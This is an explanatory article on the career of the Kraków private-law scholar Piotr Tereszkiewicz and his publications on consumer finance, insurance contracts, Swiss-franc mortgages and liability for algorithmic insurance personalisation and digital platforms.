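# Piotr Tereszkiewicz: career and work on private law, insurance and digital technology

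## Who is Piotr Tereszkiewicz, and how did his academic career develop?

Piotr Tereszkiewicz is a professor of private law at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland. Much of his work concerns contracts, especially those consumers sign with banks and insurers, and he often compares several European legal systems. Since about 2019 he has also written on digital platforms and on the use of customer data to tailor contracts. He publishes in Polish, English and German.

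Private law governs relations between people and companies, including contracts, compensation for harm, property and inheritance. It excludes criminal law and tax law, in which the state acts against a citizen. If the claimant wins a private lawsuit over a loss, the court normally orders the defendant to pay the claimant.

Such a claim depends heavily on whether the two sides had a contract, and a claimant who had one usually starts from a better position. Suppose a roofing firm run by two partners lays a roof badly, and rain ruins the homeowner's ceilings while a loose tile falls and injures a passer-by. The homeowner can sue on the contract with the firm. Under Article 471 of the Polish Civil Code, a party that fails to perform a contract, or performs it badly, must make good the loss unless it shows that the failure came from circumstances for which it is not responsible. The passer-by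 had no contract with the firm, so that claim rests on Article 415, under which anyone who causes harm through their own fault must repair it. The injured person ordinarily has to prove the fault, though the law drops this requirement for some dangerous activities and for defective products. English lawyers call this area of law tort.

### Degrees and the doctoral thesis

Tereszkiewicz's faculty profile at Jagiellonian University gives the fullest account of his career. He earned his law degree at the university in 2001. In 2005 he received the Magister Juris from Oxford, a postgraduate degree for lawyers trained outside the English common-law tradition, and defended his doctorate in Kraków. He wrote his dissertation within a European doctoral college on economic transformation and integration.

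The thesis title translates as "The liability of partners for the obligations of a general partnership". A general partnership (in Polish, *spółka jawna*) is a firm that two or more people run together without the limited liability that shareholders in a limited company have. If the firm cannot pay its debts, its creditors can claim the partners' own savings and houses. This raises the questions of when creditors can do so and how much each partner ends up paying.

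In a dispute between two partners that reached Poland's Supreme Court, the Sąd Najwyższy, the trial court described a partner's liability as personal, unlimited, joint and several, and subsidiary. For example, the roofing firm might owe the homeowner 100,000 złoty and have only 40,000.

"Subsidiary" means that the homeowner may sue a partner straight away but can seize that partner's property only once enforcement against the firm has failed. The homeowner therefore collects the firm's 40,000 first, which leaves 60,000 owing. "Joint and several" means that the homeowner can make either partner pay the whole remainder, and a sensible creditor picks the richer one. "Personal" and "unlimited" mean that this partner pays out of private wealth, with no cap. If the two partners share losses equally, the one who paid 60,000 can then recover 30,000 from the other.

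The main dispute was about that last step. One partner had repaid the firm's creditors 103,780.26 złoty and wanted half of it back. The trial court accepted the principle, subtracted half of what the other partner had paid to creditors, and awarded 31,094.42 złoty. Marcinkowska, writing on the same provisions, points out that a partner's private property remains at risk even after the partner leaves the firm.

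Tereszkiewicz turned the thesis into two books. Wolters Kluwer published the Polish one in 2008, and the Berlin publisher Duncker & Humblot published a German one, *Die Haftung der OHG-Gesellschafter für Gesellschaftsverbindlichkeiten im polnischen Recht*, in 2009. Booksellers on AbeBooks list the German book at 267 pages, as volume 178 of a series on international law. According to the blurb there, he chose the subject because the general partnership had become a considerably more important way of doing business in Poland over two decades of market reform.

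Germany has a similar type of firm, the *offene Handelsgesellschaft* (OHG) of the book's title. According to a German–Polish comparison from Europa-Universität Viadrina, § 128 of the German Commercial Code and Article 22 § 2 of the Polish companies code both make partners liable without limit and with all their assets. But unlike Polish law, German law did not require creditors to pursue the firm's assets first. A German supplier with an unpaid invoice in Poland could easily have missed this difference, so a book in German on the Polish rules had a practical use.

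### Heidelberg and the habilitation

Tereszkiewicz was a researcher at the University of Heidelberg from 2008 to 2013, working on comparative contract law with funding from the German research council (DFG). His profile lists no post for the three years between his doctorate and Heidelberg.

Comparative contract law studies how different legal systems handle the same problem, such as whether a bank must warn a customer against a bad deal. The field was busy in those years because a large group of European academics had just produced the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code of private law for the whole continent. In 2011 Tereszkiewicz published an article in German on how that draft protects people who guarantee a relative's debts. According to its title, the protection comes through *Aufklärung* and *Beratung*, roughly "information" and "advice". Heidelberg University's bibliography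 also lists his article on whether the effort to harmonise private law had created a European public.

The legal difference between a duty to inform and a duty to advise matters for the rest of his career. A bank might agree to give a woman's son a business loan only if she guarantees it. Under a duty to inform, the bank has to tell her specified facts before she signs, such as how much she might owe and when the bank could demand it. Once it has stated those facts correctly, it has met its duty, even if signing would be foolish for someone with her pension. Under a duty to advise, the bank would also have to find out about her circumstances and recommend something that suits her, and she would have a claim if the recommendation was careless. The bank can inform every customer with the same leaflet, but advising takes time with each of them and brings a legal risk that no leaflet removes.

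In 2015 he obtained his habilitation at Jagiellonian University with a thesis on information duties in contracts for financial services. A habilitation is a Polish post-doctoral degree that a university awards for a substantial body of research, and it qualifies a scholar for senior academic posts. Germany also has the degree, but Britain and the United States have no equivalent, so it is sometimes translated oddly into English. For example, the bookseller IndiePubs has a page for *Protecting Financial Consumers in Europe* (2023), which he edited with Mariusz Golecki, and the author note there lists the habilitation as an "LL.D." with the year 2015. An English reader could mistake this for an honorary degree or a second doctorate.

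### What "prof. UJ" means

His faculty page lists him as "dr hab. Piotr Tereszkiewicz, prof. UJ". "Dr hab." means a doctor with a habilitation, and "prof. UJ" means a professor of the Jagiellonian University (*Uniwersytet Jagielloński*), a post that the university itself fills. Poland also has a state title of professor, which usually comes later and which only the President of the Republic confers. Its holders put "prof. dr hab." before their names.

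The *Curriculum Vitae* of the Warsaw law scholar Konrad Osajda lists his habilitation in 2015, his post as university professor in 2019 and his professor's title, given by the President, in 2021. The title can take much longer, as it did for the sociologist Jarosław Górniak, who gained his habilitation in 2000 and the title in 2013, according to Jagiellonian University's *International Relations* page. English uses "professor" for both the post and the title, so "Professor of Private Law" in Tereszkiewicz's English biographies is a fair translation but does not show which one is meant.

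His profile doesn't date the professorship, but he received it between his habilitation and 2020, when he signed a report on a teaching project as "prof. UJ" in the university's Department of Civil Law (Namysłowska and Tereszkiewicz (2020), *Sprawozdanie z 1. edycji projektu TechLawClinics na Uniwersytecie Jagiellońskim i Uniwersytecie Łódzkim*). The latest dated evidence of the post is *A Brief Introduction to the Book ‘Protecting Financial Consumers in Europe’*, in which Tereszkiewicz and Golecki (2023) presented their volume on an Oxford law faculty blog in June 2023. It is unclear whether the President has since given him the state title. The publication list on his faculty profile stops in 2020, so the profile is weak evidence for anything after that year.

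### Visiting posts, Leuven and the law-and-economics association

Tereszkiewicz has held visiting positions at the University of Michigan Law School, at Oxford through its Academic Visitor Programme, at the Maurer School of Law of Indiana University in Bloomington, and at the universities of Augsburg, Ferrara and Zurich. His profile gives no dates for these visits, and only the Michigan one can be narrowed down. He went there as a Senior Grotius Research Fellow on a scholarship from NAWA, the Polish national agency for academic exchange, which opened in October 2017, so the visit cannot have been earlier than that.

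He is also a Senior Research Affiliate at the Institute of Commercial Law of the University of Leuven in Belgium, again with no date given. As a professor in Kraków, he teaches the law of obligations (the debts and duties that arise from contracts and harm), succession law and international commercial contracts. He has also led a state-funded research project on the insurance contract.

According to the profile, he is also on the board of the Polish Association of Law and Economics (PSEAP, from its Polish name), a field that applies economic concepts to legal rules. A scholar in this field studying an information duty would ask what the disclosure costs the seller, how many customers read it, and whether those who do make better choices. The association says it has existed since 2005, has run annual international conferences since 2010, and was the main organiser of the European association's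 2013 meeting in Warsaw.

It is unclear whether he still holds the seat. The University of Warsaw's *Prof. Jacek Lewkowicz becomes PSEAP President, Department members in management bodies* named only the three members of the 2024–2026 leadership who came from one Warsaw department.

*Protecting financial consumers in Europe* (2023), which Tereszkiewicz edited with Golecki, grew out of a project that the Scientific Advisory Committee to the Polish Financial Ombudsman ran in 2020 and 2021, according to a library record. Golecki was the ombudsman until 2021. The record does not show whether Tereszkiewicz sat on the committee.

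### The Digital Legal Clinic

Of his courses, the Digital Legal Clinic, also called the Tech Law Clinic, is the closest to new technology. He runs it in Kraków as part of a five-university project co-funded by Erasmus+, the European Union's education programme. The Catholic University of Lyon leads the project, and its partners are Radboud University in Nijmegen, the University of Eastern Piedmont, the University of Łódź and Jagiellonian University. The plan was for three yearly editions between 2019 and 2022.

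In a traditional law clinic, students help real clients. Here, law students work with students from other faculties on fictional cases based on existing or forthcoming technology, according to the project's guide to method (Tech Law Clinics, 2022). Jagiellonian University's *Tech Law Clinic* page says that candidates in Kraków must have passed the civil law exam, know legal English, and take a written translation test and an interview. The first group had sixteen law students and four from mathematics and computer science.

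All five universities set that first group the same case, which Namysłowska and Tereszkiewicz describe. A company offers a city a fleet of self-driving buses, and an AI system plans the routes and decides which passengers to collect. The system keeps refusing orders from a registered passenger who lives in a district with a reputation for poverty and danger. The passenger believes the refusals result from data that the buses gather on safety and maintenance, and from tags that users can attach to places. On this view, the company is discriminating on grounds of social origin, although nobody there decided to exclude anyone.

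The students had to work out what the passenger could claim under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Polish Civil Code and the EU's data protection regulation. The case is hard to classify as contract or tort because the passenger has already signed up to the service, but the complaint is that the company will not accept an order for a ride. Since five universities shared the exercise, it is poor evidence of Tereszkiewicz's own view of the answer.

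The Court of Appeal in Kraków and Iwona Karasek-Wojciechowicz, a practising lawyer, supported the Kraków group. The work was supposed to end in a mock trial, and an international spring school was planned in Lyon, but the pandemic prevented both. Three of the Kraków students still published an article from the work, on consumer protection and liability for damage in connection with self-driving cars. The second edition, in 2020/2021, covered blockchain and smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically. The clinic's lectures and workshops also covered the personalisation of consumer contracts, in which a seller uses customer data and automated tools to fit an offer to one person.

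## What has he published on contract, consumer and insurance law?

Most of Tereszkiewicz's work on private law concerns customers who sign complicated contracts with banks or insurers and later lose money on them. The legal question is often whether the firm only had to inform the customer or also had to give advice.

Jagiellonian University's list of his publications also includes work on Polish sales law, court review of arbitration awards, and private international law, which determines which country's law governs a cross-border contract or inheritance. He co-wrote an article for an animal science journal on ritual slaughter.

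### Information duties and mortgage counselling

His 2015 habilitation book, *Obowiązki informacyjne w umowach o usługi finansowe*, is about the duty to inform, the lighter of the two obligations. EU consumer law relies heavily on this duty. In *Foreign currency loans, restitution claims, and the European Court of Justice*, Badenhoop (2023) describes an "information paradigm", under which a firm may sell a risky product as long as it tells the consumer about the risk.

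Information duties require firms to inform customers but leave the choice to them. Information does little to help customers who buy on impulse without understanding what they sign. Many did so before the 2008 financial crisis, when badly designed sales incentives led firms to offer financial products to people who did not need or could not afford them. Defenders of these duties argue that they curb mis-selling, particularly in insurance.

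They are also hard to enforce through a claim for compensation. Suppose a bank fails to mention a risk and the customer loses money. Even if she proves the breach, she normally has to show that it caused her loss, which means showing that she would have walked away if the bank had told her about the risk. The bank will reply that thousands of people read the warning and signed anyway.

The university's profile lists the book without a summary, so it shows the subject but not what he proposes. The examiners judged the work good enough for the habilitation, but that is little evidence of how later scholars received it.

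In a 2016 chapter he took up a possible supplement to the leaflet: counselling by a neutral third party who, unlike the bank's own adviser, earns nothing from the sale. According to its title, the chapter examines whether such counselling could work as a "nudge" toward safer financial products, with risky mortgages as the test case. A nudge makes people more likely to choose one option without forbidding the others, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level.

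Other scholars also looked for light rules. Juurikkala (2013) noted in *The New Legal Paternalism* that critics widely saw the traditional responses to bad mortgages (more disclosure, product bans and limits on interest) as clumsy and ineffective. The paper examined simplified disclosure and cooling-off rules instead.

Illinois tried compulsory counselling for mortgage applicants in 2006, and the results suggest that the advice itself had little effect. Applicants with low credit scores had to see a counsellor, while those with higher scores had to see one only if they picked a risky mortgage. The low-score group went through the review and chose much the same contracts as before. The higher-score group could avoid it by taking a safer loan, and enough did so to cut the group's use of high-risk contracts by 10 to 40 percent.

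Borrowers seem to have responded more to the nuisance of the session than to what the counsellor told them. A legislator who only wants fewer risky mortgages could accept that, but the strongest objection to the idea is that the counselling did not change the behaviour of borrowers with the weakest credit.

### Loans in Swiss francs

According to *The Impact of the Court of Justice*, Polish banks granted mortgages tied to the Swiss franc on a large scale between 2004 and 2011, and borrowers chose them for their lower interest rates and instalments. In *Bank Loans Denominated and Indexed to Foreign Currency*, Koźmiński puts the monthly instalment on a 300,000-złoty loan at about 2,100 złoty for an ordinary mortgage and about 1,400 złoty for one in francs.

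Suppose a franc costs 2 złoty when the borrower signs. She receives 300,000 złoty, but the contract records a debt of 150,000 francs. Her monthly instalment is 700 francs, or 1,400 złoty at that rate, and she is paid in złoty. If the franc rises to 3 złoty, she pays 2,100 złoty a month and has lost her advantage over the neighbour with the ordinary mortgage. At 4 złoty, she pays 2,800.

The effect on the debt is worse. If she has paid off 20,000 francs by then, the remaining 130,000 francs come to 520,000 złoty, far more than she borrowed. A bank that funded the loan by borrowing francs has no matching gain or loss, because her payments and its own debt both rise and fall with the franc. She therefore bears all the exchange-rate risk, although she is less able to manage it than the bank.

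These round numbers are close to the real ones. The franc cost about 2 złoty in mid-2008 and more than 4 for a time in January 2015, after the Swiss central bank stopped holding its currency down. The example overstates the rise in instalments because it keeps the interest rate fixed, while franc rates fell sharply over those years. That fall is part of the reason for the view, which Koźmiński also presents, that franc borrowers did not end up worse off than złoty borrowers.

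Many contracts had a second problem: the bank set its own exchange rates. It might convert the 300,000 złoty into francs at its buying rate of 1.95 and convert repayments at its selling rate of 2.05, so the borrower would owe about 315,400 złoty on the first day. The bank could also widen the gap later. A 2011 Polish law let borrowers avoid the bank's rates by paying their instalments directly in francs, but they still bore the larger currency risk.

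Borrowers achieved much more with the EU directive on unfair contract terms than they could have with claims for missing information. Under the directive, an unfair term does not bind the consumer, and she does not have to prove that she would have refused the loan. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice accepted that a Polish franc loan contract could be invalid as a whole if it could not continue without the unfair term.

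Each side then returns what it received. If the borrower in the example has paid 200,000 złoty in instalments, she owes the bank a net 100,000 instead of 520,000. In the Szcześniak ruling of June 2023, which Badenhoop discusses, the Court refused to let banks charge for the borrower's use of the money.

Tereszkiewicz has written about foreign currency loans in German, Polish and English. A German chapter from 2016 gives an interim assessment of the loans as a question of consumer law, and a Polish chapter from 2017 covers the case law of the EU Court. Both appeared before the 2019 judgment that changed the position of Polish banks. The English chapter, *Foreign currency loans under Polish law*, appeared in *European Contract Law in a Changed Banking and Financial Architecture* (2024), edited by Grundmann and Sirena.

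One of those editors has raised the main objection to the way the law has developed. In *Foreign Currency Loans and the Foundations of European Contract Law* (2023), Grundmann and Badenhoop argue that European contract law is not meant to punish, so banks should not lose the interest on money they lent. They would let the borrower choose between a złoty loan at the złoty market rate and a franc loan at the franc rate. The argument for the Court's harsher approach is that it deters banks, which have little reason to remove an unfair term if the worst they risk is a fair interest rate. Tereszkiewicz's three titles do not show whether he takes either side.

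### The insurance contract as a product

Tereszkiewicz led a project for Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) that starts roughly from the idea that an insurance policy, unlike a physical product, exists only as wording, so the insurer that drafts the wording also designs the product. The official description, NCN's *The Insurance Contract in the 21st Century*, treats insurance as a contract in law and a complex financial product in economic terms. The law gives insurers great freedom over what their policies contain, and the description gives this as the reason to protect buyers.

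The project compares Polish law with the laws of Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, France, the United Kingdom, the United States, the Czech Republic and Slovenia. (The Polish version, NCN's *Umowa ubezpieczenia w XXI w*, has Slovakia instead of Slovenia and leaves out the United States.) It also uses the Principles of European Insurance Contract Law, a model law that scholars drafted for legislators to borrow from, and examines the standard terms that insurers use.

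The description calls Polish rules on the insurance contract incomplete and inadequate for mass selling, especially as more of the market moves online. A sceptic could object that general contract law and the rules on unfair terms already fill many of the gaps, and that a detailed statute written for today's sales methods will soon be out of date. The survey of standard terms could show whether insurers exploit the gaps.

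The same grant supported the 2024 chapter on currency loans and *Robo-advisory services in the insurance sector under the EU regulatory framework* (Tereszkiewicz and Skalski, 2025). Tereszkiewicz had already written about selling insurance online in *Digitalisation of Insurance Contract Law* (2020).

### Who pays for a pandemic?

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a firm loses while it cannot trade. After a restaurant fire, for example, it covers the income lost during the closure, while property insurance covers the damage to the kitchen. In 2020 governments closed restaurants, and owners claimed for lost income even though their kitchens were undamaged.

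In *Business interruption insurance as a means of spreading pandemic-related losses* (2023), Tereszkiewicz asks whether the design and interpretation of these policies made them a suitable way to spread such losses, and how different methods of settling disputes could improve policyholders' position. He compares how courts and regulators handled the claims in the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States, and describes his answers as tentative.

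In Britain, unusually, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, brought one test case for policyholders on a representative sample of policies. In a central dispute over causation, insurers argued that the pandemic would have kept diners at home even without a closure order, so the order itself had cost the restaurant little. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in January 2021 because an insurer could not use the pandemic to reduce a payment for one of the pandemic's own effects.

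The FCA then published a table of the outcomes by type of policy, *BI Insurance Test Case* (2021), to help owners find the parts of the judgments relevant to them. Insurers had paid out £757 million by mid-June 2021, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

American policyholders brought hundreds of separate lawsuits and class actions, with very little success. Many of their policies covered only "direct physical loss or damage", and most courts held that a closure order was neither. According to the summary of the article in The Geneva Association's *The Geneva Papers* (2023), British policyholders got clearer answers and a better chance of compensation because Britain has one national insurance law, while the United States has many.

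The German cases count against that explanation, because Germany has a national insurance law too. In the same journal issue, Ulrich Stahl compared British and German claims and found that policyholders won in Britain and lost in Germany, mainly because the courts interpreted causation differently. A single legal system may well settle the matter faster, but not always in the customer's favour.

A more basic objection is that private insurance cannot spread this kind of loss. Insurance works because only a few customers have a fire in any one year, whereas a lockdown hits nearly all of them at once. According to a calculation in Insurance Journal's *It Would Take P/C Insurers 150 Years to Pay COVID-19 Business Interruption* (2020), the estimated $4.5 trillion of world output lost in 2020 equals 150 years of business interruption premiums, at $30 billion a year.

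The figure comes from the Geneva Association, an insurers' body, and it counts all lost output, much of which was uninsured. But even a small fraction of it would equal many years' premiums. *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics* (He, Faure and Liu, 2023) concludes that governments should act as reinsurers of last resort, paying once losses exceed what insurers can bear. Much of Tereszkiewicz's second question would remain, because people would still argue over what the policy covers under a state-backed scheme.

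### Agents and brokers in Germany and Poland

Many people buy insurance through an intermediary, such as an agent, who acts for an insurer, or a broker, who acts for the customer. In *Ochrona klienta zawierającego umowę ubezpieczenia z perspektywy regulacji pośredników ubezpieczeniowych*, Grzegorczyk, Skalski and Tereszkiewicz (2024) compare the German Insurance Contract Act and related rules with Polish law. They ask which approach better protects customers who buy online, and how well Germany has implemented the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD), the 2016 EU law on how insurance is sold.

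The largest difference concerns advice. In Germany, an agent selling household insurance must give the customer a recommendation, but in Poland the agent has no such duty. Polish law is stricter on brokers, who must always analyse the market comprehensively, while German law lets them leave out some offers in exceptional cases. Both systems can comply with the directive because it allows countries to make advice compulsory but does not require them to.

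Each country's law is also better for customers on some smaller points. German intermediaries must give detailed information about themselves at the first contact, while Polish ones can give some of it later. But German law omits the customer's right to a free paper copy of information sent electronically, which the directive requires and Polish law recognises. German law also imposes a broker's duties on the *Anscheinsmakler*, or pseudo-broker, an intermediary who gives customers the impression of being a broker. This helps customers who could not have known the difference.

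Grzegorczyk and colleagues conclude that Germany and Poland protect customers to a similar extent. They find German law slightly more flexible and Polish law more standardised and arguably more comprehensive. This view of Polish law is more favourable than the one in the project description, but the two are compatible because the criticism in the description concerns the rules on the contract, while the article is about the people who sell it.

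The conclusion can be criticised for comparing duties only as they are written in the statutes. If most customers in a country buy from agents, the agents' lack of a duty to advise matters far more than a strict rule for brokers. Two systems with equally strict statutes could therefore treat the typical buyer quite differently. Testing this would require figures on how many customers buy through agents and how many through brokers, and on how often each group ends up with the wrong policy.

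Online comparison services are harder to classify. Polish law recognises only agents and brokers, while German law arguably treats these services as a third class. The article criticises the resulting uncertainty. A customer who picks the top policy on a comparison website needs to know whether the site owed her a broker's analysis of the market or something less.

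## Who is liable, in his view, when software recommends the wrong contract?

In Tereszkiewicz's view, the firm that sold the contract should normally be liable, even if another company wrote the software. He has developed this view in detail only for insurance. In *Liability for Incorrect Client Personalization in the Distribution of Consumer Insurance* (2021), Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz argue that an insurance distributor gives advice when its software matches a policy to a customer, so the distributor should be liable to that customer if the policy is a poor match.

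This is their own reading of the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD), and the court rulings they cite concern a different question, the meaning of "average consumer". They limit it to ordinary consumer insurance, such as car or travel cover, and leave out insurance that doubles as an investment, which falls under partly different rules.

### Why personalisation would count as advice

They call it personalisation when a system adjusts the offer while the customer stays passive, and customisation when the customer picks the options herself. Personalisation software may decide which offers a customer sees and when, or insert particular clauses into her contract. For example, the Polish insurer Ergo Hestia has used data on driving style from Yanosik, a traffic-alert app, to personalise car insurance.

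A seller with enough of this data may know more about a customer than the customer does. Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz borrow the example of Adam, who expects to visit the gym twice a week but will go only two or three times a month. A gym that knows this can charge him for the visits he expects to make. An insurer could do the same to someone who overestimates the risk of a burglary. Customers can hardly judge whether a policy suits them, because policies are difficult to compare and change often. Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz therefore reject rules that leave customers to work out what insurance they need.

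A customer who agrees to profiling hands over her data to get an offer that suits her, so she is more likely to trust the result and less likely to examine it critically. The authors would treat her consent as a request for advice, which she may even be "paying" for with her data. They suggest that in Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom such a request could be enough to oblige the broker or insurer to explore her needs.

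This step is weak because many people click on a consent box to make it go away, and agreeing to a use of data is different from asking for a service. But the argument doesn't need it, because Article 2(1)(15) of the IDD defines advice as a personal recommendation to a customer about one or more insurance contracts, whether the customer asked for it or the distributor volunteered it. The software's output is therefore advice if it is a personal recommendation, and the authors say it is once the distributor offers products adjusted to the customer's needs and situation.

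The label affects the distributor's duties. Every distributor must establish the customer's demands and needs, and any policy it proposes must be consistent with them. A distributor that gives advice must also explain why a particular policy would *best* meet those needs. A travel policy that covers skiing accidents up to a very low limit may be consistent with a skier's needs, but the distributor would struggle to explain why it was the best one for her.

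The authors also read the directive as requiring the distributor to tell the customer whether it had analysed a sufficiently large number of policies on the market. The distributor would need enough data about her and software good enough to classify the policies correctly. If her price or cover differed from the standard, it would have to explain why.

They also want to strengthen brokers' duty to advise and extend it to insurers that use personalisation. The IDD does not explicitly require insurers to advise their customers. The authors argue that data tools have made it much cheaper to get to know a customer, and that customers should have the same protection whichever way they buy.

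They go further and consider requiring everyone who sells insurance online to advise customers. A distributor could meet this duty by profiling each visitor to its website, though this would rarely produce enough data. It could also use a long questionnaire or, with the customer's consent, obtain data from another company. They accept that such a duty would force all distributors to personalise their offers, which is a drawback because they also warn that personalisation can shut high-risk customers out of insurance and exploit people's biases. They argue that even if the law required advice only in some situations, personalising an offer should be one of them.

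### What can go wrong, and who pays

Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz sort the causes of a bad fit into four groups.

| Cause | Example | Who answers to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Defective tool | The algorithm ignores an important factor | The distributor, which may have a claim against the supplier |
| Bad configuration | The distributor sets up a sound tool wrongly | The distributor, with some doubt if the customer designed the policy herself |
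| Poor data | The customer's data is out of date | Typically the distributor |
| Unfair aim | The tool favours the most profitable policy | The distributor, though the customer may struggle to prove unfairness |

The reasoning in each case is largely that the distributor chose to put the tool in front of the customer, who cannot see which part of the system failed. The one clear exception is when a customer causes the bad fit through deliberate fraud.

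The cases involving poor data are the most contentious, because insurance law traditionally requires the applicant to disclose facts that affect the risk. According to the authors, she may satisfy this duty just by consenting to profiling, as long as the distributor asks her nothing further. But the data can be misleading even if nobody lies. They mention that people bought more carbon-monoxide detectors after learning that some companies treated the purchase as a sign of a trustworthy debtor.

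An insurer could fairly object that a customer with a heart condition would then have no reason to mention it, and that other customers would pay for the resulting claims through higher premiums. But the insurer can easily address this by asking about heart conditions.

The authors are less sure about customers who design their own policies. People should be free to take risks, but few understand insurance well enough to know which risks they are taking. The authors suggest regulating customisation where a gap in cover could be ruinous, as with liability insurance, and propose personalised warnings as a compromise. These would work only if the distributor had already profiled the customer, so someone who wanted to choose for herself would still have to hand over her data.

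### An illustration: a skier without cover

The following illustration uses invented figures. It adapts an example that Tereszkiewicz used in a 2013 chapter, in which a travel agency's ski-trip page links to insurance that excludes winter sports.

A traveller books a skiing holiday online and lets the website use her booking to find insurance. The website is an insurance distributor. Its tool recommends an 80-złoty policy that excludes winter sports, although one that covers them costs 140 złoty. She breaks her leg on a ski slope, and the rescue and treatment cost 40,000 złoty. The insurer refuses to pay.

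*Digitalization's big promise and peril* (Południak-Gierz and Tereszkiewicz, 2023) examines which contract and consumer law remedies could help buyers after incorrect personalisation. Several exist, but most would do little for this traveller.

She could ask a court to strike out the exclusion as an unfair term. However, the EU directive on such terms generally exempts clearly worded terms that define the main subject of the contract, and a plain exclusion of winter sports probably does that. The directive may be more useful against software that adds harsh terms only to the contracts of people unlikely to notice them. Even then, the court would have to accept that the customer had not individually negotiated the term, and a seller might argue that a contract written for one person is individual by nature.

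**Mistake.** Article 84 of the Polish Civil Code lets a person undo a contract she made because of a relevant error about its contents. She must show that the other side caused the error, knew of it or could easily have noticed it. If she succeeds, she gets back her 80 złoty but still has to cover the bill for 40,000. This type of remedy could even harm customers. The 2023 chapter raises the case of an insurer that waits until after an accident to claim that its own tool was faulty and should never have included the risk.

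Article 388 of the Code helps a person when the other side has exploited their weakness or inexperience to obtain a grossly unequal bargain. It could help a customer who paid far too much, but this traveller paid a normal price for a policy that covers other things, such as illness, so she would probably lose.

**Unfair commercial practices.** EU law requires member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to proportionate remedies, including compensation. The traveller has a reasonable case because offering such a policy to someone booking a ski trip could mislead an average consumer. Her case would be harder if the software had instead combined several messages to play on her particular fears. As Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz point out, the legal test is how a practice affects the average consumer, while personalisation aims to persuade one individual. The test also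 applies to each practice separately, although the harm may come from the combination.

**Compensation for bad advice** fits best, because the website knew about the ski trip and recommended a policy without ski cover. With the right recommendation, she would have paid 60 złoty more and had her 40,000-złoty bill covered, so her loss is 39,940 złoty. She should also find it easier to prove causation than a borrower who says he would have heeded a warning that was never given. She accepted the tool's suggestion, so a court could readily infer that she would have accepted a better one for another 60 złoty.

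She might win this claim even if the tool's output did not count as advice, because a policy without ski cover is inconsistent with a skier's needs. *Robo-advice in insurance distribution under Polish law* notes that all distributors in Poland must analyse a customer's needs.

A closer case is a better test of the argument. Suppose the tool recommends a policy for 110 złoty that covers skiing accidents up to 10,000 złoty, while the 140-złoty policy would have covered the whole bill. The website's operator can now argue that the recommendation was consistent with her needs. But if the website was giving advice, the operator has to explain why this policy was the best one for her. If the operator cannot, she has a claim for 29,970 złoty.

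In the original case, the website may be able to recover its loss from the company that supplied the tool. If their contract caps the supplier's liability at 10,000 złoty, the website bears the other 29,940. None of this affects the traveller's claim, which is against the website.

She does have to prove what the tool recommended. *EIOPA's Third IDD Report* (Lehtmets, 2026) summarises findings by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, that AI outputs are hard to investigate because they vary between models and over time. Supervisors sometimes have only screenshots as evidence. A customer who didn't take one could struggle to prove her case, however good her legal argument.

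### Is sorting standard policies really advice?

Many insurance websites only filter a list of standard policies. A customer enters her destination and dates, and the site ranks the policies by price. An insurer could reasonably say that this is information, like a brochure, and not a personal recommendation.

*Response to Joint Committee Discussion Paper on automation in financial advice*, a reply to a consultation by the EU's financial supervisors, makes a similar distinction. It would count tools that give a personal recommendation as automated advice, but not those that provide only information or guidance. The law firm CMS also treats customisation as decisive in investment law, where a recommendation counts as advice if it takes account of the client's situation.

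Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz partly accept this. They apply the word "advice" to tailor-made products and exclude those that only roughly match a customer's profile, so their argument probably would not cover a simple price filter.

It shouldn't matter, though, that the policies are standard. A human broker who recommends a standard policy after asking about a client's health and travel plans is still giving advice. Using software doesn't change this. The Portuguese law firm VdA notes that the EU concept of insurance distribution covers both conventional and automated methods.

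The paper does not specify how closely an offer must match a customer before it becomes advice, and it also lists rough matching among the defects of a bad tool. The same poor result could therefore count as failed advice or as no advice, and a distributor facing a claim will argue that it gave none. Sellers might keep their tools crude to avoid liability. A general duty to advise would remove that incentive, but it would also require more profiling.

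The Geneva Association's *Special issue on Legal & Economic Issues of Digital Technologies in Insurance* (2025) gives some support to a wide view of advice. It summarises a journal issue that Tereszkiewicz edited with Christophe Courbage, in which Christian Armbrüster concludes that comparison sites and similar platforms must give advice, disclose conflicts of interest and tell customers if a ranking leaves out certain insurers. However, he writes from a German perspective, and German law requires advice more widely than Polish law does.

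### Platforms that sell other people's services

Tereszkiewicz's earlier chapter *Digital Platforms* (2019) deals with the related problem of how EU law should regulate platforms and when they should be liable. For example, someone might book a holiday flat through a website and arrive to find that the owner has let it to somebody else. The owner has broken the contract, but the customer may have dealt only with the website and may not know how to find the owner.

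According to the chapter, the Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 had shaped how lawmakers and scholars thought about platform liability. Under that directive, a company that stores information for its users is generally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. This rule protects a website from liability for a fraudulent advertisement, but does much less to define what the website owes a customer whose booking goes wrong.

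Tereszkiewicz compares two ways to fill the gap. One is a set of general rules for all platforms, such as the Discussion Draft on Digital Platforms, a model law by European academics. Under the draft, a platform could be liable for a supplier's failure if customers could reasonably believe that the platform had a dominant influence over the supplier. The other is a detailed law for one industry, such as the Package Travel Directive of 2015, which makes the organiser of a package holiday responsible for the whole trip, including a hotel that somebody else runs. General rules can cover business models that do not exist yet, but they leave more room for argument about who is liable. The travel rules are clearer but do not cover other services, such as a plumber hired online.

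The EU has since adopted the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Busch (2023), in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, contrasts it with the earlier mix of the 2000 directive, industry-specific laws, self-regulation and national initiatives. López Richart (2024) explains that the Act covers intermediaries that offer services in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act keeps the basic protection for companies that store users' content but adds duties. For example, online marketplaces must collect and check information about their traders' identities, and platforms must disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations.

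The Act also denies a marketplace this protection in consumer cases if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace itself, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. This rule resembles the idea in the Discussion Draft, but the Act does not make platforms generally liable when a trader breaks a contract. Whether the customer with the double-booked flat has a contractual claim against the website still depends mainly on other law.

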